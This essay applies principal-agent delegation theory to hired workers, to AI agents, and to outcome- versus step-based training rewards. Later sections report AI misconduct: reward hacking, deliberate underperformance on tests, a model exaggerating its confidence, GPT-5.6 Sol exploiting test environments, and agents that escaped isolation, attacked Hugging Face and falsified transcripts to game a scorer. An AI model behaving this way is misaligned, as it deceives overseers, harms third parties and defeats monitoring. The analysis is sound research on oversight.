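Prasad and DeVaro use a different model, but the standard model's rule for risk shows how this might happen. Suppose a scientist can choose between a safe project that always produces 10 and a risky one that produces 12 on average, with a variance of 20. If his risk aversion r is 0.5, a piece rate of β makes the safe project worth 10β to him and the risky one worth 12β − 5β². He chooses the risky project only if β is below 0.4. An employer who picked the project herself could set a higher rate to encourage effort, but one who lets the scientist choose has to keep the rate below 0.4 if she wants him to take the risky project.

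The British result is a serious problem for the claim that complex jobs suit output-based pay. Prendergast's argument was about jobs with many possible tasks and a good measure of overall performance, and many professional jobs have the range of tasks but lack a good measure. The theory of distorted measures, in which a principal may combine more delegation with a lower bonus, offers another explanation of the result.

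The finding also seems to conflict with the Danish data, where uncertainty and performance pay were most closely related in knowledge-intensive industries. Both can be true if the pattern depends more on occupation than on industry. A pharmaceutical company employs salespeople and machine operators as well as chemists, and the Danish survey recorded only the share of each company's whole workforce that received performance pay. The survey also doesn't show whether the workers with delegated responsibility were the ones who earned the bonuses.

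### Other reasons why risk and incentives might go together

Uncertainty and output-based pay could be related even if delegation plays no role, for example because less risk-averse people take riskier work. Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini made this argument about sharecropping in 2002. In the standard formula, with c equal to 1, a farmer with a risk aversion of 2 who grows a steady crop with a noise variance of 1 should keep a third of the harvest. A farmer with a risk aversion of 0.25 who grows a crop with a variance of 4 should keep half. The farmer with the riskier crop gets the stronger incentive, even though more noise would lower the best share for either farmer.

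Prendergast notes that the apparent relation would disappear if a researcher could observe the farmers' attitudes to risk, just as he expects it to disappear when a researcher observes delegation. Lo and colleagues measured such attitudes by asking sales managers how much each salesperson disliked variable pay. Those who disliked it more worked for lower commissions. So people seem to sort themselves among contracts, or firms sort them, and a study without this information may mistake a difference between people for an effect of the job.

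Managers can also choose how much risk a firm takes. In *Managerial Incentive Problems and Return Distributions* (Szalay and Yokeeswaran, 2014), a manager decides how hard to work and how risky a strategy to follow, and riskier strategies earn more on average. Managers differ in how much they dislike effort and risk. Under fairly general conditions, firms with stronger incentives have profits that are higher on average and more volatile. Every manager in the model is free to choose his strategy, so differences in delegation play no part in this result. Szalay and Yokeeswaran argue that studies that treat risk as outside the manager's control will underestimate the relation between risk and incentives, which may be why so many have found none.

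Competition could also affect both the variability of profits and the strength of managers' incentives. In a 2003 model by Raith, a change in competition increases both, although neither causes the other. The evidence is mixed. Danish firms that reported more competition did not use more performance pay, but equipment makers with more competitors paid slightly higher commissions and gave their salespeople considerably more freedom over prices.

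A different explanation is that firms use incentives to learn. In the model of He and colleagues, output equals a project's unknown profitability multiplied by the scale of the inputs, plus noise. A manager who works harder increases the scale, which makes profitability easier to distinguish from noise. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 and the scale doubles from 1 to 2. If the variance of investors' beliefs about profitability is initially 1, the variance that remains after they see output falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If it is initially 4, the remaining variance falls by more, from 0.8 to about 0.24. Better information helps investors decide how much to invest next, so those who know less have more reason to encourage effort. The result reverses if the manager is sufficiently risk-averse, because uncertain profitability also makes his income riskier.

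He and his colleagues found that executives' pay depended more strongly on performance in younger firms, in firms with fewer tangible assets and in firms whose profits analysts had predicted badly. But these firms also tend to have better growth opportunities, which they could control for only partly. When they included their measures of uncertainty, the estimated effect of risk often became less positive or more negative, but the results still did not fully show the trade-off that the standard theory predicts.

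Prendergast's theory also predicts strong incentives at young firms, because their owners have had less time to learn which instructions to give, and any instructions they write are likely to go out of date sooner. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need a measure of how much discretion the executives had, and He and colleagues do not use one.

### What these correlations can establish about cause

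The main test of the chain is whether the relation between uncertainty and pay weakens or turns more negative once delegation is in the model. This test is less demanding than it looks, because any influence that encourages both delegation and output-based pay, and is more common in uncertain settings, can produce the same result. Suppose that firms in fast-changing industries hire more professional personnel managers, who favour both practices because they learned about them on the same courses. Controlling for delegation would then reduce the estimated link between uncertainty and pay, even if delegation had never led any firm to change how it paid anyone.

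Researchers try to deal with this by finding something that affects one decision but has no direct effect on the other. The attempts so far are not very convincing. Foss and Laursen's joint model uses the same firm characteristics to explain both delegation and pay, so it relies on statistical assumptions to separate the two. Ben-Ner and colleagues use an index of how far employees take part in decisions on five issues, which they assume affects delegation but not incentives. One of the five is how to allocate profits, and employees with a say in that could well obtain a profit-sharing scheme.

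Lo and colleagues use the salesperson's dislike of variable pay as an instrument for his commission, assuming that it does not directly affect his freedom to set prices. That dislike is strongly related to commission, as the method requires. But a salesperson who dislikes uncertainty may also cut prices too readily to make sure of a sale, and a manager who knows this would limit his discounts directly. Roider's *Delegation, Risk, and Project Scope* gives another reason to doubt the assumption. In its model, a principal may delegate to a risk-averse agent so that the agent can reduce his own exposure to risk, which gives him more reason to make an effort. The agent's attitude to risk then affects delegation directly. Lo and colleagues obtained similar estimates without the instrument, which supports the correlation but does not establish its cause.

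Pay may also affect uncertainty. A firm that rewards results may encourage its staff to develop unfamiliar products, and it would then appear in the Danish survey as an innovative firm with a lot of performance pay. This is less of a problem when uncertainty is measured by the profit variance of a whole industry instead of a firm's own innovations, since one firm has little influence on its industry's variance.

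Surveys record what firms do, which may differ from what the theory says they should do. Foss and Laursen point out that their reasoning assumes firms are already well organised. If competition is too weak to remove badly organised firms, a common arrangement may be a mistake. They suggest tracking whether firms whose delegation and pay suit their circumstances do better over time than the rest. Even that would not show whether good organisation made those firms successful or success let them afford better managers. A more informative study would examine a change that made the right action less certain in only some firms, such as the sudden opening of an unfamiliar export market, and record which firms delegated more and whether their pay changed afterwards.

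## What the model implies when the agent is an AI system

Prendergast's model can apply to an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. The model requires that the principal be unsure which action is best, that the agent know more about this, and that the agent sometimes prefer a different action. For example, a shop owner might ask an AI agent to make a slow website faster. The agent could rewrite a database query, store copies of popular pages or shrink the images, and the owner may not know which would help most.

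The comparison between AI systems and hired agents goes back at least to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which likened a reward function to an employment contract. A reward function scores what an AI system does during training, and training adjusts the system to score higher. Neither a contract nor a reward function can cover every situation, because their writers overlook some cases, lack the resources to write down others, and don't know how to express some of what they want. When OpenAI, an AI developer, trained a system to play a boat-racing video game, it rewarded the points that boats collect from targets along the course. The system learned to circle around the targets and never finished the race. This is reward hacking, in which an AI system games the score that its developers train or test it on.

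Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) concluded that flawed rewards are routine rather than accidental, so designers should look for the best imperfect reward, much as economists look for the best incomplete contract. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) lists several approaches that use the same comparison, including game-theoretic methods. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the 2018 paper as mostly conceptual and turns its idea into an optimisation problem with a language model as the agent.

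### Translating the terms

| Term in the model | Hired agent | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Customers to pursue, projects to continue | Ways of doing a task |
| Uncertainty about the right action, σ | Spread of payoffs as the employer sees them | Spread of payoffs as the user sees them |
| Effort, e | Hard work | Computation |
| Private benefit, B | Enjoyment of a favourite activity | Learned tendencies that the user does not share |
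| Pay | Salary, piece rate | Training score, or the decision to keep using the system |
| Cost of observing inputs, m_e | Supervision | Reviewing the steps |
| Cost of measuring output, m_y | Measuring profit or sales | Checking the result |

B can matter even if an AI agent doesn't enjoy anything, because training may have left the agent inclined to use a familiar method or to prefer quick fixes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) says that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a flawed objective can still lead them away from what the user intended. It also cites experiments in which language models deliberately underperformed on tests.

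An employee may accept a lower salary for a job he enjoys, but a user gets no such discount from an AI agent that follows its habits, so B drops out of that part of the calculation. In the running example, where m_e is 1, m_y is 3 and B is 0.2, this lowers the gain needed to justify judging by results from 2.1 to 2.0. The difference is small, so 2.1 remains a convenient benchmark.

Pay has two counterparts for an AI system. One is the training score, which changes how the system behaves, and the other is the customer's decision to keep using it, which usually doesn't. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, can respond to it. A finished model whose parameters no longer change will not perform better because a customer might cancel, so cancelling lets the customer select among systems but does not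 motivate the one in use.

The threat may still motivate the company that supplies the system. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the agent chooses which model to run and how many tokens to spend, tokens being the pieces of text by which suppliers usually measure and bill computation. The principal sees only the final output. Billing by the token pays for inputs, and the paper instead derives the best contract that gives the agent a share of the output's value. Suppose a small model produces an answer worth 6 at a cost of 1, and a large model produces an answer worth 9 at a cost of 2.5. A supplier paid a flat fee would run the small model, and one paid a share of the answer's value would run the large model only if that share exceeded one half. This problem resembles the standard model more than Prendergast's, because the principal cannot see how much the supplier spends.

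### Steps that nobody recorded and steps that nobody can judge

The claim that people cannot supervise an AI agent's steps may mean that no record of the steps exists, as with a salesman who spends the day on the road. Or it may mean that a full record exists, but nobody has the time to read it all or the knowledge to judge it.

Missing records should be rare, because software can log every command an agent issues, every file it opens and every message it sends. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) describe a full record as a chain from the source data through the system's inference, decision and action to the effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. Gaps remain when work passes between companies, because a supplier may not share its logs. Tomašev and colleagues find that when AI agents delegate to other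 AI agents, the work is currently too opaque to tell incompetence from malice. Better record-keeping could fix much of this.

A complete log can still be too long to read. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 steps on a task and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. Reading them all would take nearly 17 hours, perhaps longer than doing the task by hand. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that the mental effort of checking long chains of reasoning and switching between tasks makes reviewers worse at finding errors. A longer log raises m_e, as distance from headquarters does for a restaurant chain. If m_e rose from 1 to 4 in the running example, the user should judge by results no matter how little uncertainty she faced.

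But length alone gives the user no reason to let the agent choose its method. If she knows that shrinking the images is the right fix, she can ask for that and check that the site loads faster. She has a reason to leave the choice open only if she could read every step and still not know whether it was a good one. Prendergast's headquarters is in this position in the Armenia example. A second AI system that reads the logs and reports anything unusual makes review quicker, but it helps her judge the method only if it is better than she is at identifying the best one.

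A user who cannot judge the steps gains little from approving each one. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that advise managers. A system that proposes the options and frames their trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep final approval. Step-by-step approval may then look like close supervision while the agent makes most of the decisions.

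Whether judging by results is any better depends on m_y. Tomašev and colleagues contrast tasks such as mathematical proof, where a program can check the answer, with open-ended research, where checking takes a lot of skilled labour. They propose that a principal should delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and should otherwise keep splitting it until each part is verifiable. This agrees with Prendergast that judging by results requires a good measure. But someone has to know what the parts should be, and the user is unlikely to know in the uncertain settings where delegation is most valuable. If the agent splits the task, it makes many of the important decisions before anyone checks the parts, and the parts may add up to the wrong project even if each one is correct.

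### How capable the agent must be

Prendergast's agent knows every payoff exactly. An AI agent may know much less, and a simple extension of his model shows how much this matters. Let q be the correlation between the agent's estimates of the payoffs and the true payoffs, so that q is 1 for an agent that knows everything and 0 for one that guesses. With two activities whose payoffs are normally distributed, as before, the agent picks the one with the higher estimate. The expected payoff of its choice is

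qσ/√π

instead of σ/√π, because only a fraction q of the advantage it expects to find is there. With a required gain of 2.1, delegation pays when q exceeds 3.72/σ.

| Uncertainty, σ | Lowest q at which delegation pays |
|---|---|
| 3 | none |
| 4 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 0.31 |

At σ = 4, only an agent with nearly perfect knowledge is worth delegating to, while at σ = 8 a mediocre one is good enough. Delegation to a more capable system becomes worthwhile at a lower level of uncertainty. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the threshold from σ = 7.4 to σ = 4.1. By this reasoning, users should give better systems more autonomy, meaning a wider range of actions the system may take without a person approving each one, even if the tasks do not change.

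The figures in the table are for a user who knows nothing about which activity is better. If her estimates have a correlation of 0.3 with the payoffs, she can assign the activity she thinks best, and the agent has to improve on her choice. At σ = 8, it then needs a q of about 0.74. The value of delegating depends on how much more the agent knows than the user, so an expert programmer should delegate less than a novice using the same system, provided that both can check the result equally well.

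The table also holds q fixed as σ varies, which may be the weakest part of the analogy. The manager in Armenia knows things that headquarters does not because he is there. An unusual task may be as unfamiliar to an AI agent that learned from published text as it is to the user. If q is 0.9 at σ = 4 but falls to 0.4 at σ = 8, the value of the agent's choice falls from 2.03 to 1.81, and delegation is not worthwhile in either case. But an AI agent can often investigate with little effort. It could try all three fixes on a copy of the website and time each one, which would raise q during the task.

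Users also have to find out how large q is. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a problem of hidden characteristics, because an organisation cannot tell without further information how well aligned a ready-made model is. Asking the agent may not help. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a user who hears an agent report its confidence and then either delegates the task or does it herself. If the finished task is worth 10, her own work would cost 4 and the agent charges 1, she should delegate when the chance of success is above 70 percent. The agent earns its fee whether it succeeds or fails, so only concern for its reputation keeps it from exaggerating. Arghal and colleagues proved that fully honest reporting is never an equilibrium in a two-round game.

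They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it the true chance of success on each task. The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. By their calculation, this misreporting eliminated 68 percent of the gains from delegation, and most of the loss would remain even if the user understood how the model misreported. The set-up gave the model a motive to exaggerate, so the result does not show how often ordinary assistants exaggerate. It is still a good reason for users to rely on past results rather than on a model's stated confidence.

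Past results can also mislead if people have corrected them. In an example from *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026), an agent gets two thirds of its tasks right and reviewers fix 70 percent of its errors, so 90 percent of the finished work is correct. A user who looks only at the finished work would overestimate the agent's accuracy by 35 percent and might remove the reviewers whose corrections raised it. Azevedo calls this masking and argues that decisions about autonomy should depend on the agent's results before correction.

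The user doesn't have to trust the agent with everything, though. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked what a principal must believe before she would delegate every decision. She must be ready to adopt the agent's expectations about every relevant quantity and, if it may not share her aims, she must also expect near-perfect alignment. Delegating one type of decision requires much less. Suppose a principal thinks rain is as likely as not, and a forecaster always gives it a 60 percent chance when it will rain and 40 percent when it won't. She should let the forecaster place any bet on rain for her, although she would bet more boldly if she saw the forecast herself. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues assume in their proofs that both parties maximise expected utility, which they admit is seldom true of people or AI systems.

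### How a trained agent differs from a hired one

In the standard theory, judging a risk-averse agent by results becomes too costly when uncertainty is high, because the principal must compensate the agent for an uncertain income. An AI system needs no such compensation, so the theory's main objection to judging by results doesn't apply to it.

Noise still makes it harder to learn from results. If one system succeeds on 60 percent of tasks and another on 50 percent, a user needs about 200 results from each before the difference is twice its standard error. A firm might wait decades for that many results from a construction manager, but if the tasks are short, it can get them from an AI system within a day by running many copies at once. This speed also favours judging by results. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that too little variety among agents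 can make failures spread.

An AI system also cannot pay for the damage it does, so a principal cannot shift losses to it by selling it the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that the equivalent of selling a firm to an AI agent would be giving it the full human objective as its reward function. As a partial step, they suggest also rewarding a social network's photo-tagging system for the network's size and advertising revenue, and penalising it for bad publicity. A developer can freely subtract points during training, but once the system is in use, its principal or other people bear the losses. Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that the principal who authorised a delegated agent is responsible for what it does.

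The case for judging by results is weaker where accidents are rare but serious. Suppose one approach always gains the user 10, while another gains her 14 but, one time in fifty, destroys somebody else's property worth 500. Counting the damage, the second approach is worth only 4 on average. A score that covers only the user's gain will always favour the second approach. Even if the score includes the damage, there is a 36 percent chance that 50 trials of the second approach will produce no accident. Reviewing the agent's steps could reveal the danger before any accident happens. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend tighter limits on irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than on drafting an email.

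Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines what happens when these losses spread through an economy. Each firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score, for example by passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The more capacity agents divert in total, the likelier a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output. This loss reduces profits but not proxy scores. The agent diverts capacity b up to the point where

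m × (marginal profit from useful work) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

Here m is the share of profits firms can expect to keep after the common loss, and ψ and b₀ describe how the proxy score grows. With a marginal profit of 1, ψ = 3 and b₀ = 1, the agent diverts 2 units when m is 1 and 2.75 units when m is 0.8. The danger created by diversion lowers m, which leads the agent to divert more.

Prices work in the opposite direction in Pinter's model. When agents do less useful work, firms need fewer employees, wages fall, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. Pinter asked language models for plausible values, and those values implied little diversion. This is weak evidence because nobody measured the values. In the main version of the model, the owner takes the agent's reward rule as given and cannot enforce how the agent uses its capacity. The model therefore describes the losses from poor control,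 but does not address whether an owner should review steps or results.

Training also differs from pay in that it changes the agent's tendencies. A bonus gives an employee a reason to leave his favourite activity without changing what he enjoys, so the firm has to keep paying it. A system trained on results may keep choosing good approaches after the scoring stops. This makes well-designed scoring more valuable than a well-designed bonus, and flawed scoring more harmful than a flawed bonus. A teacher who neglects discussion to raise test scores may return to it when the bonus ends, but an AI system that learned to satisfy a flawed test may carry the habit into tasks where nobody is testing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask argument to self-driving cars. Developers can easily reward speed but not courtesy to other drivers, so they may have to reward speed less than they could.

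The strongest reason for caution is that Prendergast's agent chooses from a list of activities that the principal knows. She doesn't know what each activity is worth, but the worst choice merely earns less. An AI agent may do something that nobody listed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. If its reward function covers only boxes, it will knock the vase over. A person with an equally narrow contract will walk around the vase, because she knows she could lose money, her reputation or her job by breaking it. Courts and customs fill the gaps in her contract, but the robot has nothing comparable unless its designers build it in. Language models have learned a good deal about human customs from text, so they probably know that people value vases, but this does not guarantee that they will act on that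 knowledge.

Pinter mentions a more serious case from 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Carroll's fixed share of output would not protect a principal here, because damage to another company is not part of the output she measures. This risk favours delegation within limits, where the user decides which files, accounts and websites the agent may use and the agent is free to choose within those limits. Herrmann and colleagues add that an agent with more options also faces different decisions from those its principal would have faced, which can make delegation more valuable or more dangerous.

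Better alignment strengthens the case for giving an agent autonomy but weakens the case for grading its results, as correlated preferences do in Prendergast's model. Suppose that with probability ρ the agent's favourite approach is also the one it judges best, and that otherwise the two are unrelated. Judging by results then improves its choice by only (1 − ρ)qσ/√π. At σ = 8 and ρ = 0.5, q has to reach 0.93 to justify the cost of measuring results, so 0.47 is no longer enough. At ρ = 0.6, no agent is capable enough, and the user should leave the agent free to choose without grading its results. Greater capability makes grading more worthwhile, while better alignment makes it less so, provided the user knows how well aligned the system is. Herrmann and colleagues point out that the classic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems.

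### Predictions that could fail

Autonomy and outcome-based grading, which scores an AI system only on its final result, could both become more common over time only because AI systems improve. A fair test of the model would therefore compare tasks or users at the same time and with the same system. Data from such a comparison could contradict several of the model's predictions.

1. Where users can check results cheaply and reliably, they will approve fewer individual steps on tasks where they are less sure of the best approach. If they approve more steps on such tasks, the central prediction is wrong.
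2. This relation will be strong where the agent knows more than the user and weak where a task is new to both. If autonomy rises just as much on tasks that are new to both, something other than the agent's knowledge must explain it.
3. On tasks that are equally uncertain, agents will have less autonomy where results are hard to check. The prediction fails if users give agents the same freedom in open-ended research as in programming with reliable tests.
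4. Cheaper review of logs will lead users to grade more on steps where their problem was a lack of time, but not where they could not judge the steps anyway.
5. A gain in capability, with alignment unchanged, will increase both autonomy and outcome-based grading. A gain in alignment that users can verify, with capability unchanged, will reduce outcome-based grading without reducing autonomy.
6. Where an agent could cause losses that its user cannot reverse, she will limit its actions even if it is highly capable and its results are easy to measure. If users grant as much freedom over bank transfers as over drafts, they are ignoring a cost that the model says they should count, or somebody else is bearing it.
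7. Any link between uncertainty and outcome-based grading will weaken once a study controls for autonomy, as it should for hired workers. If the link stays just as strong, delegation is not what connects them.

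## Grading AI systems on results or on steps during training

A developer training an AI system has to choose whether to score it on the final result, as in output-based pay, or on each step towards that result, as in input monitoring. Much of the research comparing the two methods uses mathematics problems, because a language model can write out its working line by line before it answers.

### What each method rewards

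Outcome-based grading relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a checker compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes whatever the model wrote in high-scoring attempts more likely and whatever it wrote in low-scoring attempts less likely.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common version of this method, called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others in its group. To calculate an attempt's weight, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from the attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If right attempts score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.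 If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

In step-based grading, a person or another model grades each step of a model's work. Human grades are expensive, so developers usually collect a limited number and use them to train a process reward model, which grades the rest.

Suppose the problem is to simplify 16/64, and the model makes three attempts.

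| Working | Answer | Outcome score | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | Right |
| Strike out the 6 on top and the 6 below | 1/4 | 1 | Wrong |
| Divide both by 4 to get 4/16, then divide both by 4 again and write 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | Right, then wrong |

Outcome-based grading rewards the second attempt as much as the first, although striking out digits is not a valid method. It also discourages the third attempt's correct first step along with the slip that followed. Training on more problems would correct both grading errors. For instance, striking out the 2s in 12/24 gives 1/4 instead of 1/2, so the trick would soon lose points. But a bad method that works on nearly all the training problems would survive.

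### Experiments on school mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind tested how often this happens. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also asked people to check the working behind correct answers, and counted the share of those solutions with at least one wrong step.

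One model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, which Uesato and colleagues treat as a step-based method. Another started with only five worked examples and then learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each model generated 96 solutions to every test problem. The researchers chose among them by majority vote or with a scoring model trained on either final answers or human marks for each step.

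| What the model learned from | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers (%) | Wrong steps behind right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Correct final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Correct final answers | Scorer trained on answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |

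The model that learned from final answers got almost as many problems right, and it needed far less human work because a final answer takes one to four tokens to write, while a full solution takes hundreds. But the model's reasoning was worse. In one solution, about face masks, it reached the right answer of 12 after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

The figures for wrong steps are imprecise because they come from 200 problems per model and the human markers often disagreed. If a step counts as wrong only when both markers reject it, the rates in the first two rows are 4.8 and 7.9 percent. If one marker's rejection is enough, they are 18.0 and 31.7 percent. The model that learned from answers does worse by either measure, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

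Another result makes the two methods look less different. The scorer trained only on final answers agreed with people's marks for individual steps 85 percent of the time, but with its own training labels only 77 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the scorer than working out the answer. When they rewarded the second model using this scorer's marks instead of directly for correct answers, the share of right answers with wrong steps fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent.

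They warn that mathematics is a favourable case for outcome-based grading, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Elsewhere, undesirable behaviour can raise the score, as when an assistant manipulates users into saying they are satisfied. They recommend grading outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and grading steps otherwise. In one of their examples, which is close to Prendergast's argument, a developer can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring the area and power consumption of the result, whereas judging each step would take expert knowledge of chip design.

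Hunter Lightman and colleagues published an influential follow-up in 2023. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits them with first showing that step-by-step checking improves mathematical reasoning, although Uesato and colleagues had already built a step-by-step scorer. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes PRM800K, the collection of step labels by human experts from this early work, as high in quality but expensive, slow to produce and hard to extend.

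### Why DeepSeek trained on outcomes

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model whose reasoning it had trained mainly on outcomes. The company first built an experimental version, R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that R1-Zero went straight from general training on text to reinforcement learning, with rewards for accurate answers and following a set format. The accuracy checks were simple rules, which, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), included matching the answer to a known one and running the model's code.

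As training went on, R1-Zero's solutions became longer and its results improved. It also began to reconsider what it had written, often after a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", although no one had scored it for doing so.

Its reasoning was hard to read, however, and mixed several languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own report, says its researchers started the final model from thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then rewarded it for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the report's reasoning, notes that the language reward slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek accepted this loss and rewarded one feature of the steps to make them readable. The finished model still performed about as well on reasoning tasks as a version of OpenAI's o1.

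DeepSeek's researchers had tried process reward models early on and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists their reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to say what counts as a single step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A model that scores steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and developers need extra machinery to keep retraining it.

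Their earlier work had also depended on human-supervised data that was slow to gather. At this stage they also avoided learned scorers for final answers, again because of reward hacking. A later stage covered a wider range of tasks and did use learned scores for human preferences.

### Step scores since DeepSeek-R1

Step-based grading has continued to develop, partly because a single score at the end of a long task gives little information. If an agent fails after 2,000 steps, the score does not show which steps caused the failure. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that process reward models, which score individual steps, have made it easier to credit the right steps and have made learning more efficient. It also reports that a model trained directly on these scores can exploit flaws in the reward model and score higher without reasoning better.

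These scorers also have trouble with unfamiliar work. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that they typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and another standard collection, MATH. They did worse on the harder problems than general language models asked to criticise each step. *PRO-Step* finds that research on step scores is still concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is correct. *BioPRM* (2026) extends step scoring to laboratory protocols in biology and points to similar work in science and medicine.

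To avoid paying experts, many researchers now estimate the quality of a step from what happens afterwards. *MM-PRM* describes the usual procedure, in which the model finishes the solution from that step many times and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer. If six of eight completions succeed when they start just before a line, but only one of eight succeeds when they start just after it, that line was probably a mistake.

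This is much cheaper, but the scores now come from outcomes. In the fraction example, a model that has struck out the 6s and written 1/4 will give the right answer nearly every time, so the nonsensical step gets a high score. The procedure helps assign credit but does little to catch a wrong method that produces the right answer.

When an agent uses tools, developers may have to grade it on results. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that, unlike in mathematics, the correctness of a single action in these tasks is not clear-cut, so developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. The paper proposes having a program check each step against fixed rules about the kind of data the step should produce. Such a check is harder to fool than a learned scorer, but it can only confirm that a step is well formed, not that it is a good idea.

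### Unknown steps or cheap answers

Prendergast's theory suggests that developers grade outcomes because they do not know which steps are right. DeepSeek's reasons only partly support this. Its difficulty in judging intermediate steps resembles the position of headquarters in the Armenia example. But the time needed to gather supervised data and the extra machinery for retraining are ordinary burdens of monitoring, and reward hacking is a flaw in how steps are measured.

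For mathematics, monitoring cost alone is enough to explain DeepSeek's choice to grade results. A teacher can mark the working in a school problem, so the right steps can be identified, but a program can check the answer at almost no cost. When output costs less to monitor than inputs by more than a small margin, the theory predicts output-based pay at every level of uncertainty. DeepSeek's choice is therefore consistent with the model but does not test its distinctive claim. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* likewise attributes the choice largely to programs being able to verify answers in mathematics and code, and suggests that outcome scores may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

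Even in mathematics, where people can usually tell whether a line is valid, they may not know which lines will help a model find the solution. A strict marker would penalise the wrong steps in a false start that the model notices and abandons, although the habit of trying and reconsidering may be valuable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that R1's self-correction would not have emerged if developers had rewarded every step. This is a good argument for delegation, but it is the guide's interpretation and goes beyond the reasons DeepSeek's researchers gave for dropping step scores.

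The evidence for Prendergast's explanation is stronger in long tasks with tools. Developers cannot say in advance which action is right in these tasks, so those who want step scores have to derive them from results. A proper test would compare tasks whose results are equally easy to check, but where developers know the best steps in some and not in others. If developers graded only results in both kinds of task, cost and scale would explain their choice better than uncertainty.

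### Cheating on the final score

Outcome scores can be gamed as well. One of the clearest examples comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. It measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

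METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test environment to find out about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If the attempts count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because too few of the informative long tasks remain.

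The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both are based on the same answers from the same model. Counting cheating as success overstates what Sol can do, but counting it as failure may understate it, since Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

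A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including Sol. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with two METR staff members, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

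The agents also wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. Many therefore looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. This suggests that adding a check on the steps can lead an agent to game the record of its steps as well, so a principal who relies on input monitoring needs a record that the agent cannot alter.

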